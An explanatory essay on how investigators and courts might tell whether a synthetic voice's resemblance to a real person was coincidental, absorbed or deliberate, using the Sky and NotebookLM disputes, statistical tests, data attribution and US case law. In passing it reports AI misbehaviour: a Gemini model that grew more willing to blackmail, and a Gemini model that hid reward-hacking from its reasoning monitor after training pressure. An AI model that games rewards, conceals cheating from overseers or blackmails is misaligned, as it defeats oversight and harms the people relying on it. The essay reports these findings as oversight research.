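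*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) tests whether the scores can support that use. For each of 91 artists, Frochte took the median similarity between the artist's own works and subtracted the highest median similarity to any other artist's works. A negative result means the artist's paintings typically score closer to another artist's than to each other. Frochte found negative results for 23 of the 91 artists. Delacroix's paintings, for example, had a median similarity of 0.37 with one another and 0.46 with Goya's. For most of the 23, the sample was too small to be sure of the individual result, but the total stayed between 16 and 28 when Frochte resampled the paintings.

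The confusions were between artists with something in common, such as two Russian landscape painters. A high score may therefore reflect a shared tradition, which nobody owns. The confusions also arose partly because some artists' works form very dense clusters that score close to many others. Frochte recommends correcting each score for how close the works are to their nearest neighbours in general. When each painting was scored against an artist's whole collection, this correction cut negative results from 15 to 4.

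No single measure has replaced the 2024 one. *World Editing* (2026) tested a newer measure, TPIPS, on 40 computer-generated textures that nine people with gaming experience had judged for fit with a game's art style. TPIPS scored a texture that fitted above one that didn't 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the older measure and 50% for guessing. Neither measure would be a safe basis for a ban, and matching a living artist's style is harder to define than matching a game's.

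### The comparison of Sky with 600 actresses

In May 2024 NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with Johansson. The researchers used several AI models to measure how similar Sky's voice, taken from OpenAI's demonstrations, was to the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR reported that Johansson was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others. About a dozen actresses were therefore at least as close, and the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell closer than Johansson.

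The laboratory also compared specific features. Sky's voice was slightly higher and a little breathier than Johansson's. It was also more expressive than Johansson's voice in *Her*, and far more expressive than her ordinary speech. The estimated length of the vocal tract, which runs from the throat to the lips and nose, was identical for both. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

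The deepfake-detection company DeepMedia ran another test and found no evidence of a match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice*. DeepMedia's chief executive, Rijul Gupta, thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned Johansson. The two results are compatible because DeepMedia tested whether the voices belonged to one person, while Arizona State ranked different people by similarity. Two sisters' voices, for example, could rank as the most similar in Arizona State's test without matching in DeepMedia's.

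The ranking orders actresses by how close their voices are to Sky's. To judge the casting, an investigator would have to start from Johansson's voice and count how many of the 400 auditioned voices were at least as close to it as Sky's is. Suppose the count were 80, perhaps because a call for warm, charismatic voices attracted many actresses of this type. A panel choosing one tape at random would then have had a 20% chance of picking a voice that close. If the count were 2, the chance would have been 0.5%, and the choice of Sky would look much more suspicious. Arizona State's result is consistent with either count, and outsiders can't check which is right because the tapes aren't public.

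The 400 auditioned voices are the right *reference population*, the other voices against which an investigator judges whether a resemblance is unusual. Famous film actresses are a substitute, but film studios selected them too, possibly for some of the same qualities that OpenAI wanted.

### The scores in David Greene's complaint

The reference population is also the main weakness in the voice evidence against Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations between two synthetic hosts. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026, alleging that the male host has his voice. The complaint, *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), relies partly on tests by a forensic software company. The tests reportedly gave a "confidence rating of 53-60%" that Google had used Greene's voice to train NotebookLM's software.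 The company's ratings run from −100% to 100%, and anything above 50% counts as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

An exhibit shows that the percentages came from four speaker models, which compared Greene's voice with the NotebookLM voice and gave scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.53. These appear to be cosine similarities, which the company multiplied by 100 and called confidence. The scale also suggests this because, unlike a probability, a cosine can be negative.

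The meaning of such a number depends on the model. In Tang and Groh's tests, scores from TitaNet and WeSpeaker, two of the models named in the exhibit, differed by only about 0.06 on average from the share of listeners who answered "same person". For resemblyzer, the model that agreed best with listeners overall, the average difference was 0.34. A score of 0.6 from one model may be stronger evidence than 0.6 from another. Adjusting the scores to fit listeners' answers largely solves this for real voices but works less well for synthetic ones, because listeners are less likely to answer "same person" for a pair with a synthetic voice than for a real pair with an equally high score.

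Even a well-adjusted score would predict only what listeners would say, so it can't establish whether Google trained on Greene's recordings. The score would be just as high if Google had hired an actor who naturally sounds like Greene. A model trained on Greene's recordings, along with thousands of others, could speak in a voice nothing like his and score low.

The company also compared the NotebookLM voices with other NPR hosts, who scored 0.35 at most. This makes it less likely that the male voice simply resembles everyone with a public-radio manner. But the complaint includes no comparison with voice actors suited to the part of a relaxed, friendly American podcast host. If one such actor in 50 scored above 0.53 against Greene, a company that auditioned 200 of them would expect to find about four who did. If only one in 10,000 did, the resemblance would be hard to explain by chance.

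### How strongly a likeness suggests that someone aimed at it

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that forensic scientists normally assess a voice comparison by both similarity and *typicality*, or how common the shared features are in the relevant population. If two recordings share a feature that many speakers have, the match is weak evidence that the speaker is the same. The paper rejects the idea that everyone has a unique and stable "voiceprint", because one person's voice varies with age, health, mood and style, and different people's voices overlap.

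The *likelihood ratio* expresses the strength of the evidence as a single number. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. In court, the explanations are usually that the known person spoke in the disputed recording or that somebody else did. For a casting, the ratio would be

P(close match | someone aimed at it) / P(close match | nobody aimed at it).

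In the hypothetical audition of 400 voices, a close match is a voice more than two standard deviations towards the target. About nine voices would be that close, so a panel that wanted a soundalike would almost certainly find one, and the numerator of the ratio is about 1. If the panel's taste had nothing to do with the target, it would choose such a voice 2.3% of the time, and the ratio would be 1/0.023, or about 43. If the panel innocently liked qualities that the target happens to have, it would choose a close match 28% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

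The same voice, with the same similarity score, is thus about 12 times weaker as evidence in the second case. The difference comes entirely from what the panel liked, which no analysis of the finished voice can reveal. The finding that 2% of actresses were closer to Sky than Johansson was does not establish a ratio of 50 for OpenAI, because that figure describes a group of film actresses, while OpenAI's panel was choosing a warm voice from people who had answered a call for one.

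To calculate the probability that someone aimed at the likeness, an investigator needs both the likelihood ratio and the odds before considering the match. Multiplying the two gives the updated odds. If the probability before considering the match was 10%, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 43 gives odds of about 4.8 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

| Probability of an aim before considering the match | After a ratio of 43 | After a ratio of 3.6 |
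|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47% | 7% |
| 10% | 83% | 28% |
| 50% | 98% | 78% |

The starting probability has to come from other evidence, such as emails or, in the Sky case, Altman's approaches to Johansson. Two people could accept the same ratio and still reach different conclusions if only one of them already distrusts OpenAI.

A closer match is stronger evidence, even though it is harder to find on purpose. Suppose the voice lies more than three standard deviations towards the target. Only about 42% of pools of 400 would contain such a voice, so a panel looking for one would often fail. But an innocent panel that likes the target's qualities would choose one only 4.4% of the time, so the ratio of the two probabilities rises from 3.6 to about 9.5.

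All this assumes that the investigator had a reason to consider this target before hearing the voice. But complaints often begin when someone hears a product and notices whom it resembles. If 100 broadcasters are famous enough for people to notice a likeness, and a new voice has an independent 2.3% chance of resembling each, it has a 90% chance of resembling at least one. A synthetic host that reminds people of some broadcaster is therefore only weak evidence that its developers intended the likeness.

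The ratio also can't distinguish a dependent likeness from an independent one. A taste for husky voices gives a close match 28% of the time whether or not the taste came from *Her*, so the ratio between the two explanations is 1.

### How products check the voices they produce

Companies already use automatic voice checks in products, but mostly for purposes other than measuring whether an output resembles a particular person. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) announced that GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices from professional actors and that new classifiers were in development. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety report for that model, listed unauthorised voice generation among the risks. In rare cases during testing, the model had unintentionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it.

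OpenAI monitored GPT-4o's speech with a separate program that detects whether the model is using a voice that isn't on the approved list, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*. OpenAI stated that the program caught 100% of meaningful deviations in internal tests. That figure accounts for misses but not false alarms, so a program that interrupted every reply would also score 100%.

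This check would never have flagged Sky while Sky was an approved voice. It compares the output with the voices that the company chose, so it can detect when an output departs from them but not when one of them sounds like someone else.

The current equivalent covers more kinds of harm, but OpenAI has published less about how well it recognises voices. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks generated speech during a conversation and can steer, interrupt or end the conversation. Testers tried to get the models to clone voices and impersonate people, and OpenAI found that the models complied with its policy on both by default. The card gives no error rate for detecting an unapproved voice and describes no test of whether the standard voices resemble anyone.

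Customers can also create their own voices. OpenAI's guide to this feature tells them to describe qualities such as pitch, texture and pace, and not to ask for an imitation of a named person or fictional character. If they supply a recording instead, the speaker must also record a statement of consent, and the service rejects the request if the two voices don't match. This protects people from having their recordings cloned without permission. For voices made from a description, the guide warns that they "aren't guaranteed to be unique" and doesn't mention comparing them with real people's voices.

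An organisation can create up to 100 voices from descriptions, and the guide suggests changing one quality at a time and comparing the results. A customer who wanted a particular actress's voice could follow this advice and keep whichever voice sounded most like her, without typing her name. Another customer who only wanted a pleasant voice could follow the same steps and end up with a similar one by accident. A filter that checks the descriptions for names would miss both voices.

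YouTube's likeness detection comes closer to the check that an outcome rule needs, because it looks for particular people. In September 2026, YouTube added voice matching to help identify deepfakes that use a creator's likeness (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*).

A developer could compare each new voice with a list of protected people in the same way. But at the 1.47% equal error rate of the network that Chen and colleagues tested, comparing an innocent voice with 500 people would produce about seven false matches on average. Raising the threshold would remove most of them, but it would also miss more of the soundalikes the check was meant to catch.

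## How to find out what caused a resemblance

A likeness can come from coincidence, an unexamined taste or planned imitation, and a similarity score can't distinguish between them. To find out which one produced it, an investigator can rerun the process without the target, trace the training data, look inside the model and read the developer's records. The first three methods can show that the target influenced the result, but usually only the records can show whether anyone intended that influence.

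### Rerunning the process without the target

The most direct test for an independent likeness is to remove the target, run the process many times and count how often a close likeness appears. The investigator also needs to rerun the process with the target left in, because one product doesn't show how often the original process yields a likeness.

Suppose reruns give the same rates as the hypothetical audition, with a close match 28% of the time with the target and 2.3% without her. At least (28 − 2.3)/28, or 92%, of the close matches then depended on her. If the rate stays at 28% without her, there is no sign that she made a difference. Twenty reruns without the target are enough to separate these two cases, since a process with a 28% rate would produce no close match in 20 attempts only 0.14% of the time. Smaller effects are much harder to detect, and telling 28% from 20% with reasonable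 confidence would take about 440 reruns with the target and as many without her.

An investigator can delete the target's recordings from a model's training data and keep everything else the same. To run the same test on a casting panel, the investigator would have to recruit new choosers who have never heard the target. They may be younger or come from another country, and their taste in voices could differ for those reasons alone.

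The investigator must also decide what replaces the target. If Johansson had never existed, someone else would have voiced Samantha in *Her*. Choosers who have never seen the film haven't heard her voice in it or encountered its idea of a friendly talking machine. Those who have seen only a dubbed version know the idea but haven't heard her in the role, so they are a better comparison if the dispute is about how she sounds.

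Rerunning the selection without the target can show whether the likeness depended on her, but not whether anyone intended it, because unintended likenesses that depend on her and deliberate mimicry both usually disappear when she is removed. Even when there was deliberate mimicry, the likeness can remain without her if one panel member wanted a soundalike and the others would have chosen the same voice anyway.

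### A test from electoral maps

When reruns are impossible, an investigator can compare the finished product with neutral alternatives. Courts and researchers do this to detect *gerrymandering*, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. In Pennsylvania's 2012 congressional elections, Democrats won 50.2% of the vote but only 5 of the 18 seats. That result suggests gerrymandering but doesn't prove it, because Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, which can put the party at a disadvantage even on a map that nobody has rigged.

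In *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016) start from the real district map and change it at random. Each step moves one small area across a district boundary, as long as the districts stay in one piece, have no holes, have nearly equal populations and don't become too contorted. They score each map for signs of partisan bias. If the real map's score is more extreme than almost all the others, the map probably wasn't drawn at random from the valid maps.

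The difficulty is that the walk may explore only a tiny part of an enormous number of possible maps. Chikina and colleagues proved that the test works anyway. If the starting map is among the most extreme fraction ε of the maps on the walk, the result is significant at

p = √(2ε).

With ε = 0.0001, p is about 0.014, so a map drawn at random from the valid ones would look that extreme at most 1.4% of the time.

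The proof is short in the case where the real map is the single most extreme one. Suppose it is a random draw, and the walk has k steps and therefore k + 1 maps. Let q(m) be the probability that a walk starting from map m meets nothing as extreme as m. The design of the steps makes every map on the walk a random draw too, and makes the walk equally likely to run in either direction. A map in the middle is the most extreme if it beats all the maps before it and all the maps after it. Neither stretch is longer than the whole walk, so each of these has a probability of at least q(m), and together they have a probability of at least q(m)². An average of squares is never less than the square of the average. If q is the average of q(m), every position on the walk therefore has at least a q² chance of holding the most extreme map. Only one position can hold it, so

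(k + 1)q² ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1/√(k + 1).

Here ε is 1/(k + 1), so the bound is √ε. The factor of 2 comes from allowing for a few maps more extreme than the real one.

The square root is necessary because ε itself can understate how often a result would occur by chance. Chikina and colleagues give the example of a walker who moves one place up or down at random on a huge ring of numbers. Over 10,000 steps, the starting number is the lowest about 0.4% of the time, 40 times as often as 1 in 10,000.

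The Pennsylvania analysis used walks of about 1.1 trillion steps, with four definitions of a contorted map and two measures of bias. All eight results were significant at p < 0.0004. In one, the real map was more extreme than every other map on the walk.

An investigator could apply the same test to a synthetic voice with adjustable pitch, breathiness and pace. Starting from the released voice, a program would make small random changes, each as likely as its reverse, and reject any that broke the written brief. It would record how similar each voice was to the target's. If the voice was chosen by casting, the rejected audition tapes already provide the alternatives, so the investigator doesn't need to generate any.

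The investigator has to choose the similarity measure without regard to the disputed voice. A claimant who tried 20 similarity programs whose errors were independent, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that flagged an innocent voice. Chikina and colleagues used the variance of the vote share across districts and the gap between the median and mean shares, because both are standard measures and nobody could accuse them of tailoring these to Pennsylvania.

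Even a very unusual result doesn't prove intent. It shows only that the panel didn't choose at random from the acceptable voices, which is true of every panel. In the hypothetical audition, the panel chose on quality alone, yet about 43% of winners would be among the 5% of candidates closest to the target. Those panels would fail the test without having compared anyone to her.

The investigator could avoid these false alarms by comparing the winner only with equally warm voices, but that would also hide a taste for warmth that the panel had picked up from *Her*. The test can therefore rule out luck, but the same result can come from an independent liking for the target's qualities, a liking acquired from the target, or a deliberate search for a soundalike.

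### Tracing the training data

If the target's recordings were in the training data, the investigator can retrain the model without them, but a trait can survive this even when the data caused it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini picked up from fine-tuning on another model's answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. They found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts did not. They don't yet know which examples carry the traits after filtering. An investigator should therefore try replacing the target's recordings with other people's as well as deleting them, and shouldn't treat a likeness that survives deletion as proof that the recordings didn't cause it.

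Retraining a large model for every suspect recording would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate each recording's influence instead. They calculate the small change in the model's weights that would make each training clip more probable, and do the same for the disputed output. If the two changes point in the same direction, training on the clip probably pushed the model towards the output. In the simplest method, the clip's influence score is the dot product of the two changes.

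Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, show why such a score is hard to interpret. They fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second clips and generated 480 pieces from each. Some clips scored highly for almost every piece, whatever it sounded like. The researchers therefore split each score into three parts:

score = influence on all outputs + influence on a group of outputs + influence on this output.

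A clip's score for a piece has three parts. The first is the clip's average score over all the pieces. The second is the difference between its average over a group of related pieces and that overall average, and the third is the remainder. The first part accounted for about 1% to 65% of the variation, depending on the model and the method. A famous actress's recordings might likewise score high because they taught the model to speak clearly. To support a complaint about one voice, the recordings would need a high score in the part specific to that voice.

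Han and colleagues checked the scores by deleting the 3,000 clips with the highest scores for a given prompt and fine-tuning again. On average, this lowered the probability of that prompt's outputs more than deleting 3,000 random clips did, even after allowing for the effect on related outputs. The extra drop was between 0.3% and 2.3% per *token*, a short unit of sound. It appeared in all four models and with both methods they tested this way, so the scores do reflect causes, though a listener may not notice such a small change in probability. The check also took a lot of computation, with 25 deletions for each model and method, or 200 in all, each requiring at least one new round of fine-tuning.

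Influence did not closely follow musical similarity. When the researchers grouped the pieces by which clips had influenced them, two pieces in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. An investigator who searches the training data only for clips that sound like the output could therefore miss the ones that influenced it.

Similarity search is much cheaper, though, and doesn't require access to the model. Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, measured how well it works when the right answer is known. They fine-tuned music models on a few clips of one melody, instrument, musician or genre, generated new pieces, and searched for the original clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. In the main tests, which used three clips for all but the melodies, these were the shares of the original clips that appeared in the top ten results:

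| What the clips had in common | Share found in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Instrument | 47% |
| Musician | 31% |
| Melody | 24% |
| Genre | 10% |

These results are far better than chance, but a search would still miss most of a musician's clips. Success ranged from 14% to 49% across the music models. Additional training of the search method raised the figure for musicians to 35%, but it fell to 21% when the developer had used six clips instead of three. A commercial model may learn from thousands of recordings of one person, among millions of others.

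Similarity search also can't show that the developer used a clip, because a natural soundalike's voice would match the target's recordings too. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) takes a more causal approach by making the model unlearn the generated item and then looking for training items on which the model has become worse. *ARIA* (2026) tries to identify whether a song influenced the output's melody, harmony, rhythm or timbre, which would be useful if a dispute concerned only one feature of a voice.

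All of this work concerns music or images, so its accuracy for speech is uncertain. If it did apply to speech, strong influence from the target's recordings would be evidence that the likeness did not arise independently. Weak influence would not rule out that she had shaped the tastes of the people who chose the voice. Neither result would show whether the developer had sought out her recordings or collected them along with everything else.

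### Looking inside the model

*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait in a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a developer needs only a description of the trait to obtain one. The model produces some answers that show the trait and others that don't. A program records the activity behind each answer as a long list of numbers, averages each group and subtracts:

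persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model is writing strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

The same vector can help a developer screen training data. Suppose for simplicity that activity consists of two numbers. Teasing answers average (4, 3) and plain answers average (1, −1), so the persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), with length 5. The proposed training answers average (2.5, 2), which puts them at (2.5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 3.1 along the vector. The model's own answers to the same questions average (1, 0), or 0.6 along the vector. The training answers are therefore 2.5 units further towards teasing, half the distance between the plain and teasing groups, and the developer can expect them to make the model tease more. Scoring each answer separately would show which ones contribute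 most.

A related method provides evidence that internal activity can predict a change in persona. OpenAI linked an internal pattern to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and found that the size of the pattern's increase predicted which models would be misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper on this work, also reports that the pattern can predict misalignment. But OpenAI measured the increase after fine-tuning, so the result supports detecting a changed persona early more than predicting one from the data alone.

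Suppressing the pattern is a stronger test of cause than a correlation. It almost eliminated bad behaviour in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective in the model trained on bad legal information, so the pattern was not the only cause in every case.

To isolate a likeness, an investigator should take the model's activity for the target's speech and subtract its activity for equally warm speakers who don't sound like her. Subtracting the activity for neutral speech would give a vector that mostly represents warmth and other general qualities. If suppressing the vector from the warm-speaker comparison removes the likeness but leaves the warmth, the model was probably relying on something specific to her.

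Finding a vector for a famous person doesn't show that fine-tuning put it there. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for four traits, extracted early in a model's pretraining, could still steer the finished model. Any model trained on a lot of text about Johansson may represent her manner. The investigator therefore needs to find out whether activity along the vector rose during fine-tuning or preference training, and whether the disputed output depends on that activity.

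Published persona vectors mostly represent general traits, such as the extremes of the Big Five personality dimensions, and one performer's manner may be harder to isolate. If an investigator isolated it, the test could show whether a likeness drew on the target or came from a general style. It couldn't show whether the likeness was deliberate, because a model may use what it knows about a person without anyone intending it.

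### Reading the records

To find out whether anyone intended the likeness, an investigator has to read the brief, the scores, the messages and the notes on rejected candidates. A message asking for "someone like Samantha" would be strong evidence of deliberate mimicry. Finding no such message is weaker evidence against it, because people can make the same request aloud.

Dates can rule out some explanations. In the Sky case, the casting records undermine the claim that OpenAI hired a substitute after Johansson refused. Dates can also show when a company learned of a likeness, for example if a similarity check flagged the voice the day before the company approved it.

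When a model does some of the choosing, investigators can also examine its written reasoning. OpenAI found that a reasoning model it had trained to give wrong answers sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". A model imitating an actress might likewise mention her, though training can stop a model from mentioning such things.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to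 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

This could seriously mislead an audit. Suppose there were 100 cheating solutions at the start and 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned the cheating in about 89 of the first group and 80 of the second. An auditor who counted only the admitted cases would report that cheating had fallen by 10% when it had risen by 26%. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

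A company could damage the records its employees keep in the same way. If managers reprimand anyone who writes that a tape sounds like Johansson, employees will stop writing it, but they may keep choosing the same tapes. A better policy would require employees to record any likeness they notice and punish only those who concealed one.

### An audit that doesn't look for an agreement

Competition regulators face a similar problem with prices. Two sellers' pricing software may learn to keep prices high, even though the companies never agreed to do so and neither program contains an instruction to collude. Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that regulators audit the sellers' data rather than search for an agreement.

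The audit measures *regret*, the extra profit a seller could have made by pricing differently. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more over the periods when that price was charged. The average gain from these replacements is the *calibrated regret*. A competing seller should have little regret, because it would already have cut any price that was too high to maximize its profit. A seller has high regret if it keeps its price high when it could earn more by undercutting its rival.

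A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout, but this can miss a problem. Suppose a seller charges $10 in half the periods and $9 in the rest. Charging $8 would have earned $2 more in each of the $10 periods but $3 less in each of the $9 periods, and no other change would have helped. No single fixed price would have earned more overall, so the simpler test shows no regret. Replacing only the $10 price with $8 would have earned an average of $1 more per period, which the calibrated test counts as regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) proved in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a rival can manipulate algorithms that meet only the simpler standard into charging more than the competitive price.

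An auditor could calculate something similar for a casting. Suppose the written criterion is warmth, and the panel rejects a voice it scored at 8 for one it scored at 7 that costs the same and sounds like the target. The panel gave up a point of warmth and should be able to say what it got in return. One such choice could be a mistake, but if the panel repeatedly gave up points and nearly always got a closer likeness, an innocent explanation would be hard to believe. A panel that gave up no points might still have a taste for warmth that came from *Her*, so this audit can provide evidence of a preference for the target beyond the written criteria, but it can't rule out a dependent likeness.

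Hartline and colleagues also found that a seller can pass their audit by overstating its costs, since a price of $10 looks competitive if the product costs $9 to make. A panel could similarly claim that it wanted a warmer voice than it did. To make this harder, each member should score every tape alone, before any discussion, and the company should keep the scores.

### What a developer would have to keep

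The developer can't know in advance who will complain, so its records have to be complete enough to test for a resemblance to anyone. Most of these records can't be recreated later.

| Test | What the developer has to keep | Why it can't wait for a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the process | Code, settings, random seeds, the starting model, and every comparison with a code for the rater who made it | The raters will have heard about the dispute |
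| Comparing with neutral alternatives | The written brief, all candidates including the rejected ones, and a similarity measure chosen in advance | The company could choose the measure that clears it |
| Tracing the data | A copy or exact list of the training data, its sources, and any models that wrote part of it | Web pages change, and developers retire old models |
| Looking inside the model | The model saved at several points in each stage of training | Later training overwrites the earlier weights |
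| Finding an aim | Individual scores, reasons, messages, and the model's reasoning in unedited form | People reinterpret their choices once they know the accusation |

Saved versions of the model take up the most space. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would need 14 terabytes. Soubki and colleagues' method for measuring how much each training step changed a trait requires the versions immediately before and after that step. Most of the change in their mathematics experiment came early, so a developer with limited storage could save every version at the start of a run and fewer later.

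Some tests also require the process to generate more evidence. An auditor of prices needs to know what other prices would have earned, and a program that always charges the same price doesn't produce that evidence. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* sets the standard that it should be possible to modify any low-regret algorithm to collect the data for an audit, with only a small increase in its regret and in the time it needs. The equivalent for voices would be to have the panel score some randomly chosen tapes it would otherwise skip, including warm voices that sound nothing like the favourite.

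Outsiders also need to know that the developer hasn't altered the records or released them selectively. In the Sky case, OpenAI gave documents to The Washington Post after the dispute had begun, so readers had to trust that it hadn't left out anything important. A developer can reduce this problem by giving a third party a *cryptographic hash* of each record when it creates the record. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. The hashes don't reveal the contents to the third party, but an auditor can later use them to check that none of those records is missing or changed.

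## Who answers for a likeness that nobody intended

American law on imitated voices grew out of disputes with advertisers who had hired impersonators on purpose. Its rules are hard to apply when a casting panel or a training run produces a resemblance that nobody intended. Copyright law applies even to people who copied unknowingly, but it doesn't protect voices. A performer who objects to an unintended likeness therefore has to rely on rules that courts made for other situations, and the result often depends on what the developer knew or wanted.

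### Advertisers who hired imitators

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When she refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had a licence for the song, so copyright was no obstacle. In Midler v. Ford (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that sellers commit a wrong under California law if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court did not hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising was unlawful. A jury later ordered the agency, but not Ford, to pay Midler $400,000.

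Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992) began more like an ordinary casting. The agency Tracy-Locke wanted a gravelly voice for a Doritos commercial inspired by a Tom Waits song, and auditioned several singers without finding one it liked. A recording engineer then recommended Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The agency's staff were startled when they heard him. A producer worried about the law asked Carter to sound less like Waits, but the creative team and the client didn't like the result. The agency also recorded another singer. Frito-Lay heard both versions, learned of the legal risk and chose Carter's. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 for the use of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld both awards.

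Waits would have had a much weaker case if the agency had hired one of the first gravelly singers, because the jury had to decide whether the defendants had imitated his voice or only his style, which anyone may use. The decisive evidence was that the agency and its client had heard versions that sounded less like Waits and had turned them down.

### Knowing use and honest mistakes

California gives performers two kinds of publicity claim. The first, under Section 3344 of its Civil Code, covers anyone who "knowingly uses" another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The second comes from earlier court decisions and doesn't depend on the statute.

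The word "knowingly" in section 3344 would seem to protect a developer who never noticed a resemblance. In Midler, the court held that the section did not apply to Ford's commercial because the voice was the backing singer's, not Midler's, and "likeness" meant a visual image. Midler won on the judge-made claim instead. On the court's reading, section 3344 covers a clone made from someone's recordings but not a hired soundalike, even if the company chose the soundalike on purpose.

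That claim can be stricter. In Eastwood v. Superior Court (1983), which concerned a tabloid's use of Clint Eastwood's picture, a California appeals court noted that mistake and inadvertence are no defence to it. This makes sense for photographs, because an advertiser that prints the wrong woman's photograph by accident has still used her face. When one voice merely resembles another, it is less clear that anyone has used something belonging to the target. The imitation in Midler and Waits was deliberate, so neither court had to decide what happens when the target shaped the choosers' taste without anyone realising it.

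### A songwriter who copied without knowing it

Copyright law deals with this kind of influence. In Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs (1976), the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat the same two short musical phrases in almost the same pattern.

Judge Richard Owen concluded that Harrison had found the tune by trying one possibility after another until he came to a combination that pleased him and that he thought would please listeners. In Owen's view, it pleased Harrison because his subconscious knew it had already worked in a song he didn't remember. Owen did not believe that Harrison had copied on purpose, but still ruled that he had infringed the copyright.

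Harrison's search was a selection process in which he produced the candidates and his own taste decided which one survived. A casting panel whose idea of a friendly machine comes from *Her* would be in much the same position. If the rule in Bright Tunes applied to voices, it would prohibit a dependent likeness as well as deliberate mimicry, but it would allow an independent likeness, because creating the same song independently is not infringement. In American copyright law, intent mainly affects the damages. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringed, and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing.

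The evidence would be much weaker for voices. A close match to a famous song is good evidence of borrowing, but voices often match by chance, and a panel's taste for husky voices makes a match equally likely whether or not the taste came from the film. A judge who inferred unconscious borrowing from a resemblance and the target's fame would condemn many likenesses that did not come from the target.

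### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American discrimination law has a useful test for side-effects that a decision-maker foresaw. Massachusetts used to rank every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney once earned the second-highest score on such an exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly foresaw that the preference would disadvantage women.

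In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court accepted that an inevitable effect can support an inference that someone wanted it, but warned that such an inference is not the same as proof.

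If Feeney's "at least partly" test also applies to OpenAI's word "deliberately", a panel breaks the rule when it chooses a tape partly because it wants the resemblance to Johansson, but not when it recognises her in the tape and chooses it anyway for its warmth. Under the formal definition of intention by Ward and colleagues, by contrast, a panel's liking for the target could fail to count as part of what it intended just because the rival voice was cheaper. Feeney's test is easier to apply to groups with mixed motives, although someone still has to find out what the motives were.

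### The case against Google's podcast host

David Greene's lawsuit over the male host in NotebookLM tests these rules on a synthetic voice. His lawyers argue in the complaint that Greene's voice and mannerisms "cannot and would not be" in the podcasts unless Google had trained on them. They also argue that "regardless of the precise technical means used", Google deliberately made the host sound like him. They say Google chose the voice as the default from several options because podcast listeners would find it familiar, and that it built no filter to prevent imitations of Greene.

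The argument about training doesn't account for people who naturally sound alike. Google spokesman José Castañeda said the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some listeners had named the former technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of the comedy podcast Armchair Expert instead of Greene, as one would expect if the voice belonged to a common type.

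But hiring an actor doesn't disprove deliberate imitation, because Ford's agency also hired a professional. Google would have to show why it picked this actor and what it told him to do.

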